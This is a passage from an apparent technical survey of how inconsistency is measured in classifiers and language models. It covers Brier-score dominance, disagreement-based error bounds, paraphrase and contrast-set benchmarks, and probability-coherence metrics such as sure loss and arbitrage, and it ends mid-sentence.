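A coherent forecast can still be less accurate than an incoherent one, despite the theorem. If a claim is true, a coherent model that gives it 0.1 and gives its negation 0.9 has a total Brier score of 1.62, about three times the 0.52 of the incoherent model in the table. The theorem also can't rank two different coherent forecasts, because neither scores better in every outcome, and which one is more accurate depends on the outcome that occurs.

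A correction that is guaranteed to improve the Brier score can still lower accuracy. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and any probability above 0.5 counts as a yes. The model says yes to both, so exactly one answer is right. The correction changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, which lowers the total Brier score by 0.045 whether the claim is true or false. The answers are now yes and no, so they are either both right or both wrong. If the claim is false, accuracy falls from 50% to zero. This can happen because accuracy is not a strictly proper score, as it treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike.

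Absolute error fails in a similar way. For the model that gives 0.6 to both a claim and its negation, the two absolute errors add up to 1 whichever is true. They still add up to 1 when both probabilities change to 0.5.

If the rule is false, the correction can make even the Brier score worse. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to both "the boat sank in the Pacific" and "the boat sank in the Atlantic". Someone who wrongly assumes that one of the two must be true would raise both to 0.5. If the boat sank in the Indian Ocean, this correction raises the total Brier score from 0.18 to 0.50.

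Mathematicians have since relaxed the conditions on the scoring rule. Predd and colleagues assumed that the total penalty is the sum of a separate penalty for each claim, and that the rule is continuous, meaning the penalty never jumps as the probability changes. In later proofs, Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss dropped the first assumption. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), Pruss then replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that no weaker one would be enough.

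Pruss also constructed a proper scoring rule for which the theorem fails. With two possible outcomes, each forecast has one score per outcome, and the two scores can be plotted as a point. Under his rule, the points for coherent forecasts form two separate arcs, with a gap where the probability passes 50%. Some incoherent forecasts have points just inside the gap, and no coherent forecast beats them in both outcomes. The theorem holds for the commonly used Brier and logarithmic scores because both are continuous.

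### Estimating error from disagreement

Under additional assumptions, agreement on unlabelled data shows that several classifiers trained on scarce labels are right. Researchers can then use disagreement between the classifiers to estimate the error rate or set an upper bound on it.

One such result concerns co-training, a method in which two classifiers learn from different views of the same example. For a web page, one classifier might see the words on the page and the other the text of links that point to it. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) proves an upper bound on each classifier's error based on how often the two disagree. The proof assumes that the views are independent given the true label, so once the topic of a page is known, its words give no further information about the link text. Frequent agreement between the classifiers must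 then come from the label.

Among the examples that the second classifier gives a certain label, let d be the share that the first classifier labels differently. If d is below one half and the sample is very large, the first classifier's error rate on examples that truly have this label is at most d/(1 − 2d). With 5% disagreement, for instance, the maximum is 0.05/0.90, or 5.6%. For smaller samples, the theorem adds a margin for sampling error.

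The bound holds only up to a renaming of the labels. Two classifiers that both swapped "sport" and "politics" would agree perfectly and always be wrong. A few labelled examples can rule this out. The independence assumption is harder to satisfy, and Dasgupta and colleagues call it "at best only approximately true in practice". Two copies of one classifier never disagree, however many mistakes they make. The same problem arises when a single neural model answers two related questions, because both answers depend on the same weights and training data.

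*Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) describes how later researchers weakened this assumption. Some allowed a limited dependence between the views. Others required only "expansion", which roughly means that one classifier is always confident on some examples where the other is not. These conditions are enough for co-training to succeed, but some condition on how the views relate is still necessary. Wang and Zhou themselves proved that two classifiers can improve by labelling examples for each other if they disagree enough at the start. Disagreement is useful because a classifier's labels add no information for another classifier that already gives the same answers.

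With three classifiers it is possible to calculate the error rates exactly. Platanios (2015) showed this for classifiers that make independent errors and mostly do better than chance. For yes-or-no questions, two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and they agree on a share a₁₂ of the examples, independence gives

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

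Three classifiers give three such equations in three unknown error rates. Suppose that the first and second agree on 74% of examples, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so the first classifier's error rate, e₁, is either 0.1 or 0.9. Both solutions fit the data, because replacing every error rate e with 1 − e leaves the agreement rates unchanged. If we assume that most of the classifiers beat chance, e₁ is 0.1, and the error rates of the second and third are 0.2 and 0.3.

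If the errors are not independent, the result can be badly wrong. Three classifiers that all fail on the same 10% of examples and are right on the rest always agree, so the equations give each an error rate of zero. With more classifiers, Platanios could drop the assumption of strict independence and estimate the error rates by finding those that make the classifiers as independent as possible, though these estimates are not guaranteed to be correct.

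*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) added logical rules between different questions. The data came from NELL, a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal". Two example rules are that nothing is both a city and an animal, and that every cat is an animal. If a phrase is probably a city and a classifier labels it an animal, the classifier has probably made an error. The method searches for the error rates and true labels that best fit all the rules. The rules also help with the problem of reversed answers, since reversing every answer would label a phrase that is neither a city nor an animal as both. Where the rules can't show whether the answers are reversed, the method relies on the assumption that most classifiers beat chance.

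Platanios and colleagues tested the method with six classifiers on about 554,000 noun phrases. With seven mutually exclusive categories, its estimates of the classifiers' error rates were off by an average of about 2.5 percentage points. The best competing method, which did not use the rules, was off by about 3.8 points. With eleven categories and a richer set of rules, the figures were 3.0 and 4.9 points.

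Methods of this kind can fail when the data change. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) compares three versions of an upper bound on the error of image classifiers. Each version relies on a search for a second classifier that agrees with the original on familiar data but disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. The bound is valid only if the search finds enough disagreement. On one new set of photos, the classifier's actual error was 9.3%, and the three bounds were 14.9%, 19.4% and 28.7%, all above it. An attack on the data at a level of 50% raised the actual error to 35.7%, but the bounds were 15.4%, 20.2% and 28.5%, all too low.

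## How is inconsistency measured when the model gives labels or answers?

Most tests of consistency report measures other than the violation rates ρ and τ. For labels and answers, these measures differ in the questions the model is given, what is counted and what the count is divided by, so the same answers can get very different scores.

Suppose a model answers five paraphrases of a question with A, A, A, B and B, and A is correct. Five answers form ten pairs. The As form three matching pairs and the Bs form one, so pairwise agreement is 4/10, or 0.4. The majority share, the fraction of answers that are the most common one, is 3/5, or 0.6. The table compares this case with three others.

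| Answers (A is correct) | Pairwise agreement | Majority share | All agree | Accuracy | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, B, B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A, A, A, B, C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B, B, B, B, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, A, A, A, A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only accuracy and "all correct" require knowing the right answer. The other measures can't distinguish five right answers from five identical wrong ones.

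### Agreement between paraphrases

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) applied pairwise agreement to factual knowledge. Its benchmark, ParaRel, contains sentences with a missing word, such as "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...". A consistent model fills both blanks with the same television network. For a fact with n wordings, the score is the fraction of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of wordings for which the model's answers match.

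BERT-large answered 48.1% of facts correctly in their original wording, but only 29.5% correctly in every wording. Its answers to two wordings of the same fact matched 61.1% of the time. This pairwise agreement was 65.2% for facts it got right in at least one wording and 48.1% for facts it never got right.

In more recent tests, models answer in free text. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions in *Same Question, Different Answers*, including short factual questions from SimpleQA and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions where the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across the paraphrases. They also report the share of questions with at least two different results, shown here as "conflicting results".

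| Model and test | Accuracy, original wording | Change in accuracy with majority vote | Mismatch rate | Conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | +0.1 points | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | −3.4 points | 19.1% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | −0.4 points | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B, GSM8K | 94.2% | −1.9 points | 4.1% | 16.5% |

Taking a majority vote over the paraphrases changed GPT-4.1's result on about one in seven SimpleQA questions, but improvements on some questions offset losses on others, so its accuracy barely changed. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model's answers are stable. Among the Qwen 3 models, larger ones and those that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent. All 13 models are older than the current generation, so the size of the problem may have changed.

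### Correctness on whole groups

A model that ignores the details of a question will do well on paraphrases, because the right answer never changes. To test whether models respond to details that matter, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, edited test examples slightly, usually in ways that changed the correct answer. For instance, they changed "two" to "three" in a true caption about two dogs in a photo. A contrast set consists of the original example and its edited versions. The score is the fraction of sets in which the model gets every example right.

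A BERT classifier of film reviews was right on 93.8% of the original test set and 84.2% of the edited reviews, and it got every review right in 77.8% of the sets. The gap was larger for a grammar parser, which had to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it describes the demanding. The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of the pairs.

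These scores depend heavily on accuracy, since a model with more right answers will complete more sets by luck. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, correct for this. Suppose a test has n pairs of questions and a model gets a of the 2n answers right. If every arrangement of its right answers is equally likely, the probability that exactly c pairs are fully right is

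P(c | a) = C(n, c) · C(n − c, a − 2c) · 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. The numerator counts the ways to choose the c complete pairs, the pairs with one right answer, and which answer is right in each of those. With two pairs and two right answers, for example, there are six arrangements. Two of them complete a pair, so the probability of one complete pair is 1/3.

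Relative consistency is the probability that an equally accurate model would complete no more pairs than the tested model did. It is close to zero for the parser, which completed 17.3% of the pairs, while a model with its average accuracy of 55.3% would complete about 30% by chance. The parser usually attached the phrase to the same word in both sentences, which makes exactly one answer right. A reading-comprehension model completed almost the same share, 17.6%, but its accuracy was only 40.1%, and its relative consistency was 97.8%.

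The formula assumes that all questions are equally hard. In practice, some pairs are harder than others, so right answers tend to fall in the same pairs. A high relative consistency can therefore reflect differences in difficulty between pairs.

The 2026 benchmark by Gu and Chen also requires every answer in a group to be right, but its versions isolate particular logical operations. GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the reworded question right in 98.7% of cases when the rewording was a surface change, such as a switch to passive voice. This fell to 84.6% for double negation and 72.4% for the contrapositive, which turns "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The overall score of 60.3% does not show this difference. For o4-mini, all three figures were at least 98%.

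### Implied questions

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether models' correct answers are consistent with their answers to questions those answers imply. If a model correctly answers "1" to "How many birds?", it should answer yes to "Are there any birds?" and no to "Are there 2 birds?" The score is the fraction of implied questions the model answers correctly, counting only those whose original question it also answered correctly. This resembles 1 − τ, except that it excludes cases where the original answer is wrong.

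Three models that answer questions about images scored between 72.5% and 75.0%. They did well on questions such as whether there are any birds (87% to 92%) but scored only 42% to 50% on questions that rule out an alternative, where guessing would give 50%. One model had a module for counting objects, but when asked whether there was one more object than it had just counted, it was right only 22.4% of the time. The researchers suggest this happened because numbers were common in the training answers but rare in the training questions.

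The denominator includes only questions that the model got right, so each model is scored on a different set of implied questions. A weak model might get only the easiest original questions right and so be scored only on easy implied questions. To compare models fairly, researchers can also report results for the original questions that all the models answered correctly.

A test based on negation avoids this problem because it needs no correct labels and can include every pair. Li, He and Li report a same-side rate, the share of pairs where a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to a statement and its negation. Judged by its first-word probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B answered no to both in 196 of 480 pairs. When it wrote out its probabilities as numbers, both were on the same side of 0.5 in only 57 pairs.

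### Networks of linked beliefs

Some tests check many answers against a network of rules. In *BeliefBank* (2021), Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues asked Macaw, the question-answering model from the sparrow example, questions about 85 animals and plants. They connected its answers with 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". Their inconsistency score is the number of rules that the model's answers break, divided by the number of rules whose "if" part those answers affirm. This is a version of τ that counts rules instead of tuples. Macaw's consistency, 1 minus this score, was 72.5%.

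Most of Macaw's errors were false statements that it accepted as true, such as the claim that a poodle is a bathroom. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. Such a model satisfies most rules of the form "if X is a dog, X has a tail", because it accepts the conclusion anyway. Its inconsistency shows up in rules that exclude something, such as "if X is a dog, X is not a fish".

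Checking answers two at a time can miss a contradiction. "Ann is taller than Bea", "Bea is taller than Cal" and "Cal is taller than Ann" cannot all be true, although any two of them can. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore evaluates sets of answers together. The model receives facts and rules and answers several linked questions about them. The researchers translate the answers into logical statements and check whether all of them can be true together. They also report the revision cost, the number of statements that must change to remove the contradiction, which is one in the height example.

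Noticing a contradiction in a text is a different ability from giving consistent answers. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) includes a test of whether models notice contradictory statements about where objects lie on a map. GPT-4o pointed out the contradiction in 15% of 380 cases, and o4-mini in 99%.

Professional guidelines can also supply the rules. When medical researchers assess whether a clinical trial may be biased, they answer detailed questions in five areas, and fixed rules turn the answers into a judgement on each area. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) compares these derived judgements with the ones that language models give directly. In one area, only GPT-5.1's direct judgement was right in 384 cases, and only the derived one in 11. In another area, only the derived judgement was right in 196 cases, and only the direct one in 91. The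 best models very rarely broke the simplest rules, which determine which questions apply, so testing only those rules would have missed most of the conflicts.

### Producing an answer and judging it

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured consistency as the proportion of cases in which a model's judgement of its own earlier answer agrees with that answer.

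The researchers had the model write a correct answer and a deliberately wrong one, then judge one of them without being told which it was. If they had only asked whether its answer was correct, a model that always said yes would score 100%. For other tasks, they asked the model to choose between two texts shown in random order. A model that guesses would score 50% in both designs.

GPT-4 averaged 75.8% and GPT-3.5 averaged 79.1%. GPT-4's score ranged from 95.3% on factual questions to 52.0%, near chance, on a task where it had to write in character and then identify the character. These results are from June 2023 and are weak evidence about current models.

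A mismatch on this test can also come from a lack of skill. Suppose a model tries to write a wrong answer to a sum but accidentally writes the right one, then judges it correct. This counts as inconsistent, although the model never contradicted itself about the sum. Pres and colleagues extend the idea to models' descriptions of their own behaviour. For example, a model that says it would refuse a request should refuse when it receives that request.

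### How researchers build related examples

The simplest method is to change an example mechanically, such as by swapping the two sentences in a symmetry test. This takes almost no effort, and the new examples need no checking as long as the rule is valid.

Templates produce many examples from a few patterns. ParaRel combines 328 sentence patterns with facts from a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Elazar and colleagues took patterns from existing collections and Wikipedia and wrote others themselves, and two other experts reviewed them all. To check the patterns, they asked graduate students whether pairs of completed sentences meant the same thing, and included some pairs that did not. The students answered as intended for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the other pairs.

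ParaRel measures consistency only on relations with one correct answer, because a model can give different answers without contradicting itself when several are correct. For example, Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names each of them once has not been inconsistent. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) does the same in a revised version of the benchmark.

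Knowledge graphs can supply rules as well as facts. Kassner and colleagues turned the entry "dog, has, tail" into the rule that if X is a dog, X has a tail, and removed false rules by hand. They also assumed, in what they describe as an approximation, that neighbouring categories in a hierarchy, such as birds and fish, exclude each other.

Edits that change the correct answer are harder to automate. Experts wrote the contrast sets, which took one to three minutes per example for most datasets and about 15 minutes for grammar. They didn't look at any model's answers while writing, to avoid tailoring the test to that model's weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues checked whether the edits had made the examples harder by giving four of the tests to researchers who hadn't written them. Human scores hardly changed on film reviews (94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after), but fell from 95.2% to 88.4%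 on Quoref, a reading test. The model's score on Quoref fell by 15 points, so greater difficulty may explain part of that drop.

Ribeiro and colleagues generated implied questions with a program that analyses grammar. If an implication is valid, people should be able to answer the implied question from the original question and answer alone, so they asked crowd workers to do this without seeing the image. For questions about images, the workers gave an answer 99% of the time, and 97% of those answers were right. They answered only 13% of unrelated control questions, which shows that they weren't simply guessing.

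Language models now do much of the rewriting. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases and removed any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information, and a separate NLI model checked that each version entailed the other. GPT-4.1-mini may overlook mistakes in its own paraphrases, but human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs were equivalent, and stricter checks with several judges didn't change the conclusions.

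Even a few faulty paraphrases can matter when a single disagreement makes the whole group count as inconsistent. If 4% of paraphrases changed the meaning of the question, about 18% of groups with five paraphrases would contain at least one faulty paraphrase.

### What distorts comparisons

Some agreement occurs by chance. Suppose a model answers yes to 90% of questions regardless of their content. Two of its answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides by the largest possible improvement over chance. An observed agreement of 0.91 would give a kappa of (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Restricting the possible answers, as ParaRel does, also makes chance agreement more likely.

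A model that gives the same answer to every question gets a perfect consistency score on any paraphrase test. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each relation, such as the same city for every birthplace. It was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. Reporting such a baseline shows the problem, and adding questions with different correct answers penalises models that always give the same one.

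Refusals can also make a model look consistent. Llama-3.1 8B had conflicting results on only 4.2% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 29.7% for GPT-4.1, because it almost always declined to answer. In a related test on part of SimpleQA, it did not attempt 95.3% of the questions and answered only 1% correctly. Leaving refusals out of the score would create another problem, since a model could then avoid contradictions by refusing difficult versions of a question. Reports should therefore give the refusal rate alongside the consistency score.

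A model can look less logical than it is when it wrongly declines to answer. Gu and Chen found that extra reasoning left GPT-5.4's overall score at 86.6%. Its score on nested negations rose from 50% to 94%, but a fall from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some" offset that gain. On those questions, the model answered "cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, and was wrong every time. Without this category, its overall score with reasoning was 97.7%.

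When answers are free text, a judge must decide whether two of them mean the same thing. Faghih and colleagues treat 0.25 and 1/4 as identical. In ParaRel, an answer that names a city doesn't contradict one that names its country. On their reading test, Ribeiro and colleagues accept any answer that overlaps with the expected one. A stricter judge finds more inconsistency, so scores from different judges aren't comparable.

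Grading answers only as right or wrong hides some disagreement. If A is correct, the sets A, A, A, B, B and A, A, A, B, C receive identical grades. Five different wrong answers look perfectly consistent. Faghih and colleagues compared the numbers in mathematical answers and found variation that the grades had hidden, even in stronger models.

Larger groups lower the "all correct" score, for the same reason that they raise ρ, but they make at least one right answer more likely. Faghih and colleagues interpret this "any correct" score as a sign of knowledge that the model fails to retrieve reliably, but lucky guesses also raise it. Five random guesses at a yes-or-no question would include at least one right answer 97% of the time. Pairwise agreement does not inherently depend on group size.

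### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on what a researcher wants to know.

| Question | Suitable measure | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Does rewording change the answer? | Pairwise agreement | Accuracy, refusals and a constant-answer baseline |
| Is the model right however the question is worded? | All correct | Group size and accuracy on single questions |
| Does the model notice details that change the answer? | Contrast sets | Score expected by chance at the same accuracy |
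| Does it accept what follows from its correct answers? | Implied questions | Number of original questions it got right |
| Can all its answers on a topic be true together? | Satisfiability of the whole set, and revision cost | Number of questions and rules per set |
| Does it agree with its own earlier answers when judging them? | Agreement between producing and judging | Accuracy in each role |

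Pairwise agreement and satisfiability can be computed without correct labels, so they are useful for monitoring a model on new questions. However, both are scores for a whole test. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) addresses the separate task of predicting whether a particular answer is right, using consistency across contexts.

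## How is inconsistency measured when the model gives probabilities?

Incoherence comes in degrees, so researchers measure how large each violation is instead of only counting violations. They use several scores, and two sets of answers that are equally incoherent on one score can differ widely on another.

### Ten rules for probabilities

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on ten consistency rules, using questions about future events. Each example in the table breaks its rule. A stands for rain tomorrow, B for wind and C for hail, unless otherwise stated.

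| Rule | Formula | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | Rain 0.7, no rain 0.4 |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(A′), if A and A′ mean the same | "It will rain" 0.7, "rain will fall" 0.4 |
| Implication | p(A) ≤ p(B), if A implies B | Heavy rain 0.5, any rain 0.4 |
| Conjunction | max(p(A) + p(B) − 1, 0) ≤ p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B)) | Rain 0.7, wind 0.6, both 0.2 |
| Disjunction | max(p(A), p(B)) ≤ p(A or B) ≤ min(1, p(A) + p(B)) | Rain 0.3, wind 0.2, at least one 0.6 |
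| Conjunction plus disjunction | p(A) + p(B) = p(A and B) + p(A or B) | Rain 0.5, wind 0.4, both 0.2, at least one 0.8 |
| Disjunction in parts | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B and not A) | Rain 0.5, wind without rain 0.2, at least one 0.8 |
| Conditional probability | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | Rain 0.5, wind if it rains 0.6, both 0.4 |
| Chained conditionals | p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B) = p(A and B and C) | Rain 0.5, wind if it rains 0.6, hail if both 0.5, all three 0.3 |
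| Total probability | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × (1 − p(B)) | Wind 0.5, rain if windy 0.8, rain if calm 0.2, rain 0.6 |

The conjunction rule in the table has a lower limit because two events that are likely enough must sometimes happen together. If rain has a probability of 0.7 and wind 0.6, the two add up to 1.3. The probability of at least one of them can't exceed 1, so the probability of both must be at least 0.3.

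Failure rates on different rules aren't directly comparable. On prediction-market questions, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation tests but only 27% of the implication tests. Part of this difference arises because random answers would satisfy an implication half the time but would almost never satisfy an equation, such as the negation rule.

A model that answers 0.5 to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules. It fails only the disjunction-in-parts rule and the two conditional rules, because 0.5 + 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.5 do not equal 0.5. A test that leaves out those three rules would give this useless model a perfect score.

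When a model divides its probability among several categories, *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) checks that the probability of a group of categories equals the sum of its members' probabilities. It also compares complete distributions, for example before and after reordering the options, using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The distributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) have a total variation of 0.1.

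### Deviation and distance

The simplest score is the absolute deviation, which is the difference between the two sides of an equation, or the amount by which an inequality fails. If a model gives 0.7 to rain and 0.4 to no rain, the deviation is 0.1, because the two probabilities should sum to 1.

Deviations are easy to read, but the same deviation can require larger or smaller changes to the answers, depending on how many answers the rule involves. Under the negation rule, a model can remove a deviation of 0.1 by changing two answers by 0.05 each. Under the rule for conjunction plus disjunction, which involves four answers, it can do so by changing each answer by 0.025.

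A distance score solves this problem by measuring how far the answers are from the nearest coherent forecast. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives an example about US elections, with a forecast of 0.40 for one event and 0.50 for another that implies it. Changing both to 0.45 would make them coherent, so the distance is 0.05 if defined as the largest change to any answer, or 0.10 if defined as the total of all changes. Raising the 0.40 to 0.50 or lowering the 0.50 to 0.40 would also restore coherence, and as with labels, one cannot tell from the violation which repair is right.

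### The sure loss

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes to score models with de Finetti's betting test. The score is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee by betting against the model at its own probabilities:

L(p) = max over b of min over ω of Σ bᵢ (1[Eᵢ happens in ω] − pᵢ), where Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event Eᵢ, ω is an outcome (a logically possible combination of events happening or not happening), and bᵢ is the bettor's stake on Eᵢ. When bᵢ is positive, the bettor buys tickets that cost pᵢ and pay 1 if the event happens, and when it is negative, the bettor sells them. Without the limit on the total stake, the bettor could double any guaranteed profit by doubling every bet.

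Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The bettor sells the model half a ticket on each, collecting 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. Exactly one of the two is true, so the bettor pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.05. No other bets guarantee the bettor more, so the sure loss is 0.05.

Computing L(p) is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. The result equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change to any single answer. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short proof of this known result:

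1. For fixed bets, the worst outcome for the bettor gives the same profit as the worst probability distribution over outcomes, because an average can't be lower than its lowest member.
2. By the minimax theorem, the order of the two choices does not matter. The bettor can therefore choose the bets after an opponent has chosen a coherent forecast q.
3. The bettor's expected profit is then Σ bᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ). The best bet puts the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between qᵢ and pᵢ, and earns that gap.
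4. The opponent chooses q to make the largest gap as small as possible, which is the definition of the distance.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) computed the sure loss for 15 language models. Each model received a stock's last 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and estimated probabilities for the next day's return. Four ranges of return can be combined into 14 events, such as "a fall of less than one standard deviation" or "any rise". The researchers asked about each event in a new conversation.

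In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to a small change in either direction. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each separate event and sells a third of a ticket on the combined event is guaranteed a profit of 0.0334 / 3, or about 0.011.

The average sure loss ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Models that differed a hundredfold in coherence thus differed little in accuracy on this task, where the outcomes are very hard to predict.

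The sure loss depends on which questions the researchers ask. Asking about another event can never lower it, because the bettor can ignore that event. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks, adding questions about both stocks together raised the average sure loss by 0.0024. They also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were related, and the sets with more closely related events had higher sure losses.

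Measured inconsistency also depends on whether the model can see its other answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on paraphrase, implication and sums of probabilities. When each question had its own chat, for almost every combination of model and rule, most sets of answers allowed a sure loss. When all the questions were in one chat, the share of sets that allowed a sure loss fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. GPT-OSS-120B's sure loss fell almost to zero when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in a single prompt.

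### Why the linear program is exhaustive

Andrews argues that the linear program is an exhaustive test of coherence. By de Finetti's theorem, probabilities that allow no sure loss are coherent, so answers with a sure loss of zero will pass any other test of coherence. Answers checked against only a selection of rules can pass and still be incoherent.

For example, suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to rain on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. For each pair of days, it gives a probability of 0 to rain on both. Every pair satisfies the conjunction rule, which allows the probability of rain on both days to be anything from 0 to 0.5. But if it rains on at most one of the three days, the single-day probabilities can add up to at most 1, and here they add up to 1.5.

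The linear program finds this failure. The bettor sells a sixth of a ticket on each single day, for a total of 0.25, and buys a sixth of a ticket on each pair of days, which costs nothing. If it rains on one day, the bettor pays out 1/6. If it rains on two days, the bettor pays out 2/6 and collects 1/6. If it rains on none or all three, the net payout is zero. The guaranteed profit is therefore 0.25 − 1/6, or about 0.083. Any five of the six answers are coherent, so only a test of all six can detect the problem.

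This guarantee covers only the answers tested, so one more question could reveal an incoherence. It also requires a correct list of the possible outcomes. Andrews states the program for plain events, so conditional probabilities need an extension. Paleka and colleagues treat a conditional answer as the price of a bet that is void if the condition fails.

An exhaustive test can also be too slow. The time a linear program takes grows only moderately with the number of events and outcomes, but 30 logically unrelated events have 2³⁰ (more than a billion) possible outcomes. Checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

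Dragonevskiy therefore proposes to test only groups of up to k related claims and to report the largest sure loss found. This is feasible for a fixed k, and raising k never lowers the score, which eventually reaches the full sure loss. In the rain example, the score is zero up to k = 5 and 0.083 at k = 6.

### The arbitrage metric

The sure loss is calculated as if the model's prices stay the same however much someone bets. Paleka and colleagues instead treat the model's probabilities as opening prices in a market where trades move the price. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p₀ to p₁ earns log p₁ − log p₀ if the claim is true, and log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀) if it is false. The arbitrage metric, V, is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee.

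These profits are also differences in log score. A forecast's log score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so higher is better. V is therefore the largest improvement in total log score that a replacement forecast can guarantee. It is zero for coherent answers, and by the dominance theorem it is positive for incoherent ones.

For a claim and its negation, V has a simple formula. Suppose the model gives them the probabilities a and b.

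1. The trader moves the prices to p and 1 − p, which are coherent.
2. If the claim is true, the profit is 2 log p − log a − log(1 − b). If it is false, the profit is 2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) − log b.
3. Raising p increases the profit in the first case and reduces it in the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where the two are equal. This gives p/(1 − p) = √[a(1 − b) / ((1 − a)b)].
4. Substituting this value of p into either profit gives

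V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the model's two answers imply probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 for the claim. The trader moves the claim's price to the average of these on the log-odds scale, about 0.449, and the other price to about 0.551. V is then 0.010.

The formula for a paraphrase is the same, but with b and 1 − b swapped. If the model gives 0.7 to one wording and 0.4 to the other, V is 0.095. The conditional rule also compares two estimates of the probability of "A and B", the model's direct answer and the product p(A) × p(B given A). In the table's example these are 0.4 and 0.3, so V is 0.011. For most other rules, Paleka and colleagues compute V numerically.

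They count a test as failed if V is at least 0.01, roughly the value for (0.5, 0.6), so that trivial differences don't count as failures.

Because V is a profit, researchers can add it up across different rules. Ten unrelated pairs with a V of 0.01 each have a total of 0.1. The sure loss of the ten pairs together equals that of the worst pair, because the bettor has a limited stake and does best by betting it all on that pair. V is therefore a better measure of how widespread the incoherence is, while the sure loss measures how severe it is in the worst case.

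### The frequentist metric

Paleka and colleagues' second score compares a violation with the error of a forecaster that simulates the future n times and reports the share of runs in which an event happens. If the event's true probability is p, the forecaster's estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. It uses new runs for every question, so its answers for a claim and its negation will rarely add up to exactly 1.

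The frequentist metric is the size of the violation in standard deviations of this error, rescaled so that n drops out. For a claim and its negation, it is

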